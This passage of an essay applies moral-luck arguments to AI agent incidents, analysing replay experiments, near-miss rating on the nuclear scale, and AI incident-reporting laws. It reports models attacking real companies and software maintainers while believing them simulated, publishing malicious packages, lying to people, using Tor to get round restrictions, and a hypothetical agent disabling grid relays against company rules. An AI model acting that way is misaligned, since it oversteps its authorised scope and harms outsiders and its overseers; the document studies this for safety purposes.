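In late September, the public learned within a few days about the Australian intrusion, the attempt on the US Education Department and a leak of 53 images belonging to users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. On 26 September OpenAI announced its most drastic response, a pause in training its most capable models. A spokesperson told Mills that training would resume only when OpenAI was confident it had additional safeguards and better alignment in place. By then, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were reviewing tens of thousands of incidents, some successful and some not. Most were not known to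 have caused real-world harm. The pause followed so many different disclosures that we cannot attribute it to successful attacks alone.

Two days later, OpenAI shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Ortutay reports that the company's researchers had voiced safety concerns. OpenAI said the model had become much better at completing tasks, but that the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the company had an "extremely high bar" for safety and alignment. OpenAI was responding to what the model might do after release, so its decision did not depend on whether the model had already harmed anyone.

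On the same day, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), which reports results for an earlier model. GPT-6 Astra had attacked targets outside its exercises more often than two of its predecessors. Every target was simulated, so none of the attacks could have harmed anyone. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such conduct as important evidence of a model's failings even when the model's reasoning shows awareness that it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 had also described PyPI as simulated, although it was real.

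## Replaying an AI agent's run to see how much was luck

Arguments about moral luck often depend on what someone would have done in different circumstances. Hanna stipulates that Jenny would have collaborated with a tyrant, and Zimmerman that Georg would have killed Henrik if he had heard the insults. We could not check such a claim about a real person. Researchers can come closer to checking one about an AI model, because they can return it to an earlier point in a run and see what it does.

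### How resampling works

Resampling means running an AI model many times from a chosen point in a recorded run to see how often each continuation occurs. The record contains what the model had in front of it, including its instructions, its earlier reasoning and actions, and the replies from other computers. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and a program usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so replays can differ. If the model deletes a file in 80 out of 100 replays, the estimated probability of deletion from that point is 80%. Unlike Pat, who would remember having already fired, the model remembers nothing of the other replays.

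Researchers can also edit the record before they replay it to see which facts affected the model's choice. Anthropic did this in its September assessment of the attacks by Claude models. When a replay lasted more than one action, another Claude model simulated the replies from outside computers. A language model then judged whether the agent had taken the harmful action.

Resampling estimates how likely the same agent was to choose differently with the same information. It does not measure outcome luck in the strict sense, because it varies the agent's choice and not what happens afterwards. Someone who doubts there is a fact about what Georg would freely have done could still accept that each of his possible choices had a probability.

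### The research model that stopped

One of the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July involved an unnamed research model about as capable as Mythos 5. During a capture-the-flag exercise, the model believed it had no internet access, but it could reach the internet through the machines it was attacking. After 24 hours, the exercise automatically shut down the model's target. The model went looking for the missing machine and ended up on the public internet. It spent some time testing whether this internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed replica.

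Axios reports that the model then scanned roughly 9,000 targets. It assumed the computers near its old target belonged to other competitors in the exercise. It tried to enter several and got into one, where it downloaded files and installed a script for controlling the machine remotely. At action 1,238 it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped attacking it.

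Anthropic concluded that the model's decision to stop may have been lucky, though it looks like voluntary abandonment. Nobody caught the model or blocked its way, and it gave the right reason for stopping. But when Anthropic replayed the run from that point for up to ten actions, the model stopped in only 5.5% of the replays.

The researchers then changed the evidence. In some replays they disguised the company as a fictional one, and in others they wrote the first words of the model's next passage of reasoning and let the model continue.

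| Change to the record | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| The company looks fictional | 0% |
| The reasoning opens by stating that the internet is simulated | 0% |
| The reasoning opens with a neutral statement | 14% |
| The reasoning opens by stating that the situation is real | 100% |

The neutral opening is the fairest comparison for the other two, since adding any words to the model's reasoning may change its behaviour. Even compared with 14%, the difference is very large. The model reliably stopped once its reasoning included the conclusion that the situation was real, but it rarely reached that conclusion by itself. Its restraint therefore depended on luck in two ways. The company had to have a name the model could recognise as real, and the model had to draw the obvious conclusion from it.

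The model's earlier mistake about the internet was not a fluke. When Anthropic replayed the period in which the model tested its surroundings, the model decided 75% of the time that they were simulated. When the researchers showed it only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, it never attacked the real targets, but it always began searching for a simulated target to attack instead.

Another change suggests that the testers could have prevented the attack by giving the model a way out, so whether it harmed anyone depended partly on whether they thought to do so. Anthropic added an instruction that the model could end the task without penalty if it gave a valid reason to think the exercise had broken down. When the replay began at the model's discovery that its target was gone, the model gave up within four turns every time. When the replay began later, around the model's deliberation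 about whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time.

### How long the model might have continued

A 5.5% chance of stopping within ten actions does not mean that the model had a 94.5% chance of continuing indefinitely. It would have had more opportunities to stop. Suppose that each further block of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance. The probability that it would stop at some point within 20 blocks is

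**1 − 0.945²⁰ ≈ 0.68**

On that assumption, a model that is unlikely to stop at any particular moment would still probably stop within 200 actions. But the choices may not be independent. A model that has explained away one sign that its target is real still has that explanation in its context when it encounters the next sign. In the extreme case, the 5.5% of runs that stop early are the only ones that would ever stop.

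The table compares these two assumptions with one in between, in which half the runs have an 11% chance of stopping in each block and the other half never stop. All three fit Anthropic's result for the first ten actions.

| Blocks of ten actions | Independent 5.5% chances | Half the runs never stop | Only the early stoppers ever stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 25% | 22% | 5.5% |
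| 10 | 43% | 34% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 68% | 45% | 5.5% |
| 50 | 94% | 50% | 5.5% |

Anthropic does not know which pattern is closer to the truth. Longer replays could help, because the three columns separate after a few blocks.

There is some reason to doubt the optimistic column, because an agent may become harder to stop as it goes on and so not get a fresh chance to stop at every block. In replays of the PyPI attack, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped immediately 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but it stopped only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the research model's run.

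The original run also fits poorly with a constant chance of stopping. The research model began breaking into its neighbours at action 772 and stopped 466 actions later. If its chance of stopping had been 5.5% in every block, it would have continued that long only about 7% of the time. The chance was probably lower before it noticed the company's name, as the replays with a fictional company would lead us to expect.

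These figures affect how much credit an agent should get for abandoning an attack. If Pat puts down her gun and goes home, that is some evidence that she is less dangerous. The research model's decision to stop is much weaker evidence, because the same model in the same position usually continued. If we judge a run by the choices made in it, the decision to stop still counts in its favour. A developer deciding whether to retrain or withdraw the model has more reason to look at the 5.5% than at that one decision.

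### Whether the attacks were flukes

The same method can show whether an attack was unusual for the model. Anthropic replayed a single turn from three points just before a model took harmful action, using the original model and several others. The table gives the approximate share of replays in which the model did not take the harmful action.

| Point replayed | Original model | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
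|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 is about to commit to publishing the malicious package | 23% | 100% | 85% |
| The research model is about to attack its neighbours | Near 0% | Near 0% | 75% |
| Opus 4.7 has just found the real company's website | 17% | Just under 50% | 82% |

Each of the three models usually went ahead, so none was unlucky in the sense of having made a rare bad choice. The newer models mostly did better, although Opus 5 was no more restrained than the research model when it came to the neighbours. At the point where the research model had originally stopped, Mythos 5.1 stopped in about 14% of the replays, Mythos 5 in under 1% and the other models in none. The research model's restraint was therefore unusual even for itself, but most of the models Anthropic tested showed less.

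Changing the evidence affected different models differently. When Anthropic made it clearer that PyPI was real, Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but acted against outside systems about as often as before. It stopped uploading the package by its original route only when a line stated outright that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of replays, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

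For Opus 4.7, permission mattered more. It interacted with the real company's site in about 69% of unedited replays, and in about 67% after the researchers added a registration record showing the business had existed for years. A banner forbidding access reduced the rate to about 23%, and most of those interactions were harmless reading. A direct note from the operator reduced it to zero. A developer would therefore need to correct different faults in the two models, even though both broke into a real company's systems.

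The UK AI Security Institute published its replays of the GitHub attack on 23 October 2026. Its agents had worked for so long that a program periodically replaced the earlier record of their work with a summary. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They let the model continue from there for up to 50 turns in a simulation.

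After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Yet with 16 clarifications, it still attacked or prepared to attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked or prepared to in 3 of 25 replays.

Twenty-five replays are too few to show that the model would never stop. If it had an 11% chance of stopping in each replay, it would still attack 25 times in a row about 5% of the time. But the result makes it very unlikely that the original attack was an isolated lapse. The luck was in the maintainer's refusal, at least for anyone who might have used his software.

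### Starting the exercise again

A replay that begins in the middle of an attack cannot show how often a model would have got that far. To estimate that, researchers have to give models a similar task that starts earlier. Anthropic built simulated capture-the-flag exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. It counted a run as severely harmful if the model did any of several things, such as faking an identity, deceiving a person, planting malicious code or breaking into an outsider's system. Out of 150 runs, the share that were severely harmful was 82% for Mythos 5, 33% for Mythos 5.1 and 31% for Opus 5.

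Järviniemi and colleagues used 100 simulated scenarios, each beginning with a summary of earlier failed attempts, and measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The rate was 8% for Claude Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

Both experiments found that Mythos 5 behaved worst, but they differ greatly on the newer Claude models, partly because Anthropic counted more kinds of conduct and the AI system running its simulations tried to provoke misconduct. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing models within one experiment than for predicting how often any of them would attack someone in ordinary use.

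A low rate can also hide whether a model held back or was unable to attack. When Opus 5 did not complete an attack, the main reason given in its reasoning was that the attack would be harmful or out of scope. For GPT-5.5, the main reasons given were practical obstacles. Such obstacles also led Mythos 5 to give up in one run, when it could not get an email address or open a GitHub account. Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 have almost the same score, but a more skilled successor to GPT-5.5 might overcome the obstacles. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra did attack more often, and Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that greater capability may partly explain the increase.

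### A formula for blame that leaves out the result

Replays estimate how likely a model was to act. A different probability matters for blame, which is how likely the agent thought its action was to cause harm. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, a paper he wrote with Max Kleiman-Weiner, defines a degree of blameworthiness from 0 to 1. For an action compared with one alternative, it is

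**d × (N − c) / N**

Here d is the probability of the harm if the agent acts, minus its probability if the agent chooses the alternative, or zero if that difference is negative. Both probabilities are the agent's own estimates from before it acts. c is the extra cost of the alternative, or zero if it costs no more. N is a number larger than the cost of any available action, and a larger N makes cost count for less. The agent's blameworthiness is the highest value that any alternative gives.

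In one of the paper's examples, six people will die if a man does nothing. If he pulls a lever, five will still die, but the sixth will have only a 0.2 chance of dying. If pulling the lever costs him nothing, his blameworthiness for letting the sixth person die is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. His blameworthiness for the other five deaths is zero, because he could not have made them less likely. Cost explains why we do not blame Bob much for letting Tom die if Bob could have saved him only by giving up his own life. The difference Bob could have made to Tom's chance of dying, d, is 1, but the cost to Bob, c, may be nearly as large as N.

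Suppose that Pat and Jill each believe that firing has a 0.8 chance of killing the victim, and that walking away has no downside or risk for them. Each then has a blameworthiness of 0.8, and the bird does not appear in the calculation. This result is subjectivist, but it does not prove subjectivism, because the definition leaves out the outcome by choice. The paper also says that a person must have caused an outcome to be morally responsible for it. On this account, as on Zimmerman's, Jill can be responsible for a death without being more blameworthy than Pat.

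Applying the formula to an AI agent raises the problem of whose probabilities to use. Anthropic interrupted a replay of the PyPI attack to ask Mythos 5 how likely its target was to be real. The model answered 5%. When the researchers asked why it was proceeding despite that chance, it lowered its estimate to 1 or 2% at most. Suppose the attack was certain to cause harm if the target was real, and stopping would have had no downside. The model's blameworthiness would then fall from 0.05 to 0.02 or less merely because it had persuaded itself that the target was less likely to be real.

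Halpern avoids this by assuming that the agent's beliefs are reasonable. If a reasonable agent with the same evidence would have put the probability at 0.8, we could use 0.8 instead. But the result would then measure what the agent should have believed, so it would be closer to a measure of negligence than of recklessness.

The formula also leaves out how often a model would make the same choice. Suppose a model takes an action in only 5% of replays, and the action has a 0.8 chance of causing harm. In a run where the model acts, its blameworthiness is 0.8 if it knows the risk and could stop safely without sacrificing anything. The chance of harm each time it reaches the decision is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. A developer would need the 0.8 to judge the run and the 0.04 to decide how strong the model's safeguards should be.

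### What replays cannot remove

A replay differs somewhat from the original run. The replies from outside computers are invented, and they may be less convincing or less varied than real ones. The model also continues from a record that may already contain hundreds of harmful actions, its own or another model's, which could make further harm more likely. The measured rate also depends on what the grader counts. From the same point in the PyPI run, Mythos 5 went ahead in about 77% of the single-turn replays. In another experiment, which followed the model for five turns and counted actions outside the sandbox, the rate was about 45%. Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single rate.

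Models that suspect a test can distort the results in either direction. A model that correctly decides that nothing is real may attack more freely than it would outside a test. In Anthropic's capture-the-flag simulations, every severely harmful run involved a model that believed something about the situation was fake. In 89% of the institute's runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that its tools were returning fabricated results, so its 32% figure may be higher than it would be in a real exercise.

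A model may behave better if it suspects that its alignment is being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2% of the institute's runs, while the newer Claude models raised it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement after Mythos 5 comes from better alignment. The same doubt applies to Opus 5.5, which never attacked.

A replay also doesn't remove luck in circumstances, because it keeps everything that happened before the point where it starts. The research model might never have left its exercise if its target had stayed switched on for longer than 24 hours, but researchers can't test that by running the model again from action 1,238. They can vary the circumstances too, as Anthropic did when it offered the model a way to give up, but they have to choose which of many possible changes to try.

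Training is even harder to separate from the agent. Anthropic made two versions of Mythos 5, one trained with several exercises that rewarded the model for accepting legitimate obstacles and one trained without them. Its employees found the version without the exercises more usable, and the company released it. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on a wider set of such exercises averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), compared with 4.1 for the released model.

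Mythos 5 had no control over its training, so that training is constitutive luck, like the temperament of Nagel's envious man. Researchers cannot correct for this luck by replaying the released model, however many times they do it. They can replay the attack with a differently trained version, but that may show only what another agent would do in its place, not what Mythos 5 would have done.

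## How nuclear plants and AI laws treat events without harm

Most regulators cannot rerun a near miss hundreds of times to estimate how likely it was to cause harm. Nuclear regulators instead rate near misses by what went wrong and which safeguards remained. Most reporting duties in the first rules on AI incidents exclude events that harmed nobody.

### How the nuclear scale rates a near miss

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) runs from Level 1, an anomaly, to Level 7, a major accident such as Chernobyl. Experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed it in 1990 so that officials could explain events to the public consistently. The IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) explains why the scale covers potential as well as actual consequences. Most events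 are failures of equipment or procedures that harm nobody. If only actual harm counted, they would all be rated Level 0, and the scale would not distinguish a trivial fault from a narrow escape.

Officials rate each event under three headings and use the highest resulting level. The headings are harm to people and the environment, damage to the barriers that hold radioactive material inside a large facility, and defence in depth, which means installing several safety provisions so that if one fails, others still prevent an accident. An event with no actual consequences can get a rating only under defence in depth.

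1. Work out how bad the accident would have been if every safety provision had failed.
2. Count the independent safety layers that still stood between the event and that accident.
3. Read the basic rating from the table below.
4. Consider raising it by one level if a single cause disabled several provisions, or if the event exposed bad procedures or a poor safety culture.

| Safety layers remaining | Worst accident would be Level 5 to 7 | Worst accident would be Level 3 or 4 | Worst accident would be Level 1 or 2 |
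|---|---|---|---|
| More than 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 or 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The ratings in the bottom row are also upper limits that the fourth step cannot raise. Operating reactors have separate tables, which also take into account whether anything actually tested the safety provisions and how likely such a test was.

### A power failure at Forsmark

On 25 July 2006, a short circuit in a switchyard cut off the Forsmark 1 reactor in Sweden from the electricity grid. The reactor shut down but still needed power for cooling. It had four backup diesel generators, any two of which could supply enough. A voltage surge from the short circuit had knocked out equipment that two of the generators depended on, so only the other two delivered power. Operators connected the remaining pair by hand after about 22 minutes. No radioactive material escaped.

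| Question | Answer for Forsmark |
|---|---|
| Did the event harm anyone or breach a barrier? | No, so only defence in depth matters |
| What could have happened if every provision had failed? | A melted core and a large release, so the ceiling is Level 3 |
| What remained? | Two generators out of four, which was just enough |
| Were there additional factors? | Yes, because one surge disabled two generators and might have disabled all four |
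| Final rating | Level 2 |

Lars-Olov Höglund, a former construction chief at the plant's owner, Vattenfall, said that only luck had prevented a meltdown. The Swedish regulator rejected this. Höglund's claim had some basis, because the two generators that worked relied on the same type of equipment as the two that failed. Raters can apply the scale without settling how probable a meltdown was. They count the working generators partly in the plant's favor, but can raise the rating because the same fault could have stopped those generators too.

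### Why a near miss cannot go above Level 3

The IAEA's reason for the ceiling is that these events only make an accident more likely. A single death from radiation puts an event at Level 4. The worst near miss at a nuclear plant therefore ranks below an accident that kills one person, even if the near miss could have contaminated a region. Many criminal codes similarly cap the sentence for attempted murder below the sentence for murder.

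The designers intended severity to rise about tenfold with each level. If we take that literally, a Level 7 accident is about 10,000 times as severe as a Level 3 event. If a near miss had a one-in-ten chance of becoming a Level 7 accident, its expected severity is a tenth of Level 7, which is Level 6, but the scale rates it Level 3 at most. That rating is high enough only if the chance of a Level 7 accident was no more than about 1 in 10,000. So the scale counts near misses, but it can rate them far below their expected severity.

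The scale for rating nuclear events removes some luck from the rating of real accidents. For large releases, officials base the level on how much radioactive material escaped, not on the doses people received. A prompt evacuation can keep doses small after a serious accident, so a rating based on doses would understate how badly the plant had failed. A melted core also counts heavily, even when the containment building holds all the radioactive material inside.

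The scale does not measure blame. It excludes malicious acts, and the IAEA warns against using it to compare the safety of different companies or countries. An objectivist therefore cannot cite the ceiling as evidence that failed wrongdoers deserve less blame, and a subjectivist need not object to it. The scale does, however, rank events that harmed nobody by how serious they were.

### What California and New York require

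The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) obliges companies that train the largest AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations. It recognises four kinds of incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
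- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only the fourth kind of critical safety incident, in which a model deceives its developer, is reportable without harm, and it excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. The first kind, which covers stolen weights, is not reportable until someone is hurt. The law's whistleblower provisions define this first kind more broadly, so that property damage is enough.

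New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, now uses the same four kinds, but an earlier version of the bill in the New York State Senate defined a "safety incident" by evidence of danger. A model acting autonomously without a user's request, the theft of a model's weights, or a critical failure of the developer's controls would have counted if the event gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a law firm's summary, shows that the legislature kept this test in the version it passed in June 2025.

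The governor, Kathy Hochul, signed that version in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and signed the amendment containing them on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that the amendment brought key definitions into line with California's. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the final wording, cuts the earlier bill's maximum fines from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. New York kept a shorter reporting deadline than California's. A developer has 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so.

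### Europe and the OECD

The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The definition can cover events that injure nobody, such as some breaches of rights, but it excludes attempts that lead to none of these results.

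Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which helps them show that they comply with the Act, sets deadlines that depend on the result. A developer has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Near misses have a smaller role in the code, as a possible reason for a developer to reassess a model's risks.

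The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, and an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. A near miss is therefore a hazard. These definitions impose no duties, but they let governments collect records of both kinds of event without calling a near miss an accident.

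| Rule | Does it cover events without harm? | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Only if a model deceives its developer to subvert controls | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Same as California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million, then $3 million |
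| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Possibly, if a model breaches fundamental rights | 2 to 15 days under the code | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| OECD definitions | Yes, as hazards | None | None |

In California and New York, the fines apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

### Whether federal law will replace the state rules

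Illinois has also enacted a law on incident reporting by developers of advanced AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Congress could override all three states. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June proposal by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, to preempt state laws for three years. A Senate draft in September went further. It would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

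Both were drafts, so neither relieved a developer of its duties under state law. California's law does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. California and New York also let their officials accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of their own if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict.

### Rating the failed attack on a software project

The nuclear scale covers only radiation and excludes deliberate attacks, so it doesn't apply to Mythos 5's failed attack on the GitHub project. But we can follow the same steps to see how the attack might rate on a similar scale for AI.

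Because the attack caused no known harm, the rating would depend on defence in depth. The worst possible consequence is hard to establish, because malicious code could reach thousands of organisations or very few, depending on how widely the project is used.

The remaining layers are just as hard to count, and someone could count one or two. With the safeguards off and the internet connection open, AISI had only general security monitoring, which raised the alarm after the agent had acted. The maintainer's review was a layer that worked. After it came whatever precautions the software's users took, and one member of the public did open the suspicious code in an isolated environment.

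| Worst possible accident | One layer remained | Two layers remained |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable to Level 5 to 7 | 3 | 2, or 3 with additional factors |
| Comparable to Level 3 or 4 | 2 | 1, or 2 with additional factors |

There is a good case for applying the additional factors. AISI admits that it accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and did not reconsider it quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise by permitted means. The rating would therefore be from 1 to 3, and even a 1 would record a failed attack as an event with safety significance.

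The American laws probably give a different answer. Nobody died or was injured, which rules out the first and third kinds of incident, and the harm was nowhere near catastrophic. The fourth kind requires the model to deceive its developer, but Mythos 5 lied to people on GitHub rather than to Anthropic. The agent also used Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, to get around some restrictions, but these were GitHub's rather than Anthropic's.

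If a court read "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" broadly enough to include an outside tester, it would also have to decide whether the exclusion for evaluations "designed to elicit" deception applied. It might not, because AISI's exercise tested hacking and was arguably not designed for that purpose. The court would also have to judge whether the attack demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Outsiders cannot be sure that Mythos 5 exceeded the 10²⁶ threshold, and if it did not, California would only encourage a report. New York's duty does not begin until 2027.

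New York's earlier definition would have fitted the attack much better. Nobody had asked the agent to invent people or target a stranger's project, so it was arguably acting autonomously and not at a user's request. Anthropic could still have disputed whether this was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but it could not have dismissed the incident just because the maintainer had refused the code.

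In Europe, the answer is probably also no. A failed attempt to insert code is hardly a serious cybersecurity breach, and AISI knew of no serious harm. It is also unclear whether the Act would apply to a British government body's test of a model in a configuration that was not on sale. Under the OECD's definitions, the attack was at least a hazard.

The successful PyPI attack would probably not be reportable in California or New York either, because it injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion of damage. These laws treat the lucky and unlucky agents in this pair alike, since both fall below the high threshold for harm. European officials would have more reason to treat the two differently, because a break-in to a real company's systems might count as a serious cybersecurity breach.

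### What aviation learned about confidential reports

A legislature that wanted to learn about near misses would still have to persuade people to report them. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what their clearance allowed. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

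The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), then invited pilots to report such events, but many did not trust an agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began collecting the reports for the FAA. NASA removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it normally waives the penalty for a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days.

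The argument for lenience towards disclosed near misses runs as follows.

1. Often only the people involved in a near miss know that it happened.
2. If disclosure leads to harsh treatment, fewer of them will disclose.
3. Near misses reveal dangers that will cause accidents if nobody corrects them.
4. So harsh treatment of disclosed near misses will lead to accidents that someone could have prevented.

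Denmark provides some evidence for the second step. In 2001 it gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment for most of what they reported. Naviair, the country's air traffic control company, received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. Danish law also made it an offence to withhold certain reports, so immunity may not explain the whole increase. Reports of aircraft coming too close together rose much less, from 15 to between 40 and 50, which suggests that many of the new reports concerned smaller problems.

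The argument poses a problem for treating failed AI misconduct as gravely as successful misconduct. A failed attempt often has no victim to expose it. If disclosing a failed break-in leads to the same investigations and delays as a successful one would, the developer has a reason to keep quiet and a good chance of getting away with it.

### The reply, and its limits

One reply is that aviation never protected pilots from punishment for every violation. The FAA's waiver covers inadvertent violations and excludes crimes and accidents. A pilot who deliberately flew at another aircraft and missed could not avoid punishment by reporting the incident to NASA, and such a system would not help Pat either.

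Because accidents are excluded, luck helps determine who is protected. Two pilots might misread the same instruction and cross the same runway, but only the one who hits something loses the protection. The rule doesn't depend on thinking he deserves more blame. Investigators will learn about a collision whatever he does, so they have less need to offer protection in return for his cooperation.

An AI incident also involves at least two parties, the developer and the model. A pilot usually reports her own mistake, while a developer reports what its model did. Regulators could promise not to fine a company for an honest mistake in its test and still expect it to retrain or restrict the model. That would not punish the person who made the report, though withdrawing a profitable model may cost the company far more than any fine.

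Regulators can instead be strict about concealment. Let C be what disclosure costs a company, F the fine for hiding an incident, and q the probability that a hidden incident comes out anyway. If it comes out, the company pays both C and F. A company that cared only about money would disclose when

**q > C / (C + F)**

The table shows how likely exposure would have to be under the fines in New York's final law and under the highest fine in the earlier bill. The disclosure costs are invented.

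| Cost of disclosure | Fine of $1 million | Fine of $3 million | Fine of $30 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 83% | 63% | 14% |
| $1 million | 50% | 25% | 3% |

Treating a disclosed near miss gently lowers C, and punishing concealment raises F, so both encourage disclosure. The thresholds are probably lower in practice, because companies also worry about their reputations and about employees who might talk. But the calculation suggests that a $1 million fine does little by itself when disclosure is expensive. The calculation also assumes that the law requires a report. In California, F is currently zero for most failed attacks, so a developer that considered only the fine would never disclose them.

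Confidentiality is harder to provide for AI companies than for pilots. NASA can disguise one pilot among many thousands, but only a few companies train the largest models, so the details of an incident may identify one of them. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish only combined, anonymous information. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If the summary is vague enough to protect the companies, other developers may not learn from it what to fix.

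*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by LawAI, a research organisation that studies AI law, adds that it is unclear what consequences the reports will have. It also points out that the law does not protect outside evaluators from retaliation. Pilots and controllers in the aviation schemes could report without their employer's permission. An outside evaluator who sees a model attempt something terrible and fail has no comparable protection under California's law, and may depend on the developer for future work.

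## A thwarted catastrophe and the possible responses to it

Suppose two power companies in neighbouring regions use copies of the same AI agent to manage their control systems. Each agent's job is to reduce unnecessary equipment disconnections. Most of these come from protective relays, devices that detect a fault such as a fallen line and cut off the affected equipment before the damage spreads. Each agent works out that it could meet its target immediately by switching off every relay in its region. Each writes in its reasoning that the company forbids this and that a fault could then destroy transformers that take months to replace, but sends the command anyway.

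In the north, the command fails because the password it needs expired the night before. In the south, the password is valid and the command shuts off the relays. Lightning strikes a line there that afternoon, no relay disconnects it, and the failure spreads. Two million people lose power, some of them for weeks, and 40 die.

The northern agent made a complete attempt to switch off the relays. Neither agent was trying to kill anyone, so both were reckless about the risk of death, like Malone with his revolver. The southern disaster also required two pieces of bad luck. If the weather had stayed calm and an engineer had switched the relays back on by evening, the southern agent would have done exactly what it set out to do and harmed nobody. Anyone who wants the response to depend on the outcome has to decide whether the relevant outcome is the relays being switched off or the deaths.

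### Other ways the command could have failed

Suppose the company's passwords last 90 days and an employee always renews them a day late. The password is then expired on one day in 91, so a command sent on a random day would fail about 1% of the time. An expiry rule is a safeguard of a kind, but the company did not design it to stop an agent that normally has a valid password, so it should treat this failure as chance.

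| Why the relays stayed on | What the developer learns about the agent | What the company learns about its defences |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance:** the password had expired | It will send the command | They would have failed on almost any other day |
| **Interception:** a program blocks any command to switch off several relays | It will send the command | One safeguard works against this route |
| **Incapacity:** the agent writes the command in the wrong format | It will send the command but cannot yet write it correctly | Nothing, because the command never tested them |
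| **Change of course:** the agent cancels the command in time | It will start, and may stop | Nothing |

If an agent cancels the command because people could die, that counts in its favour. Even then, one good decision may not show how the agent would act again, since the research model rarely repeated its good decision in replays. If the agent cancelled because it noticed a monitor, the same change in a human would not count as voluntary under the Model Penal Code.

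### Whether an AI agent can be blamed

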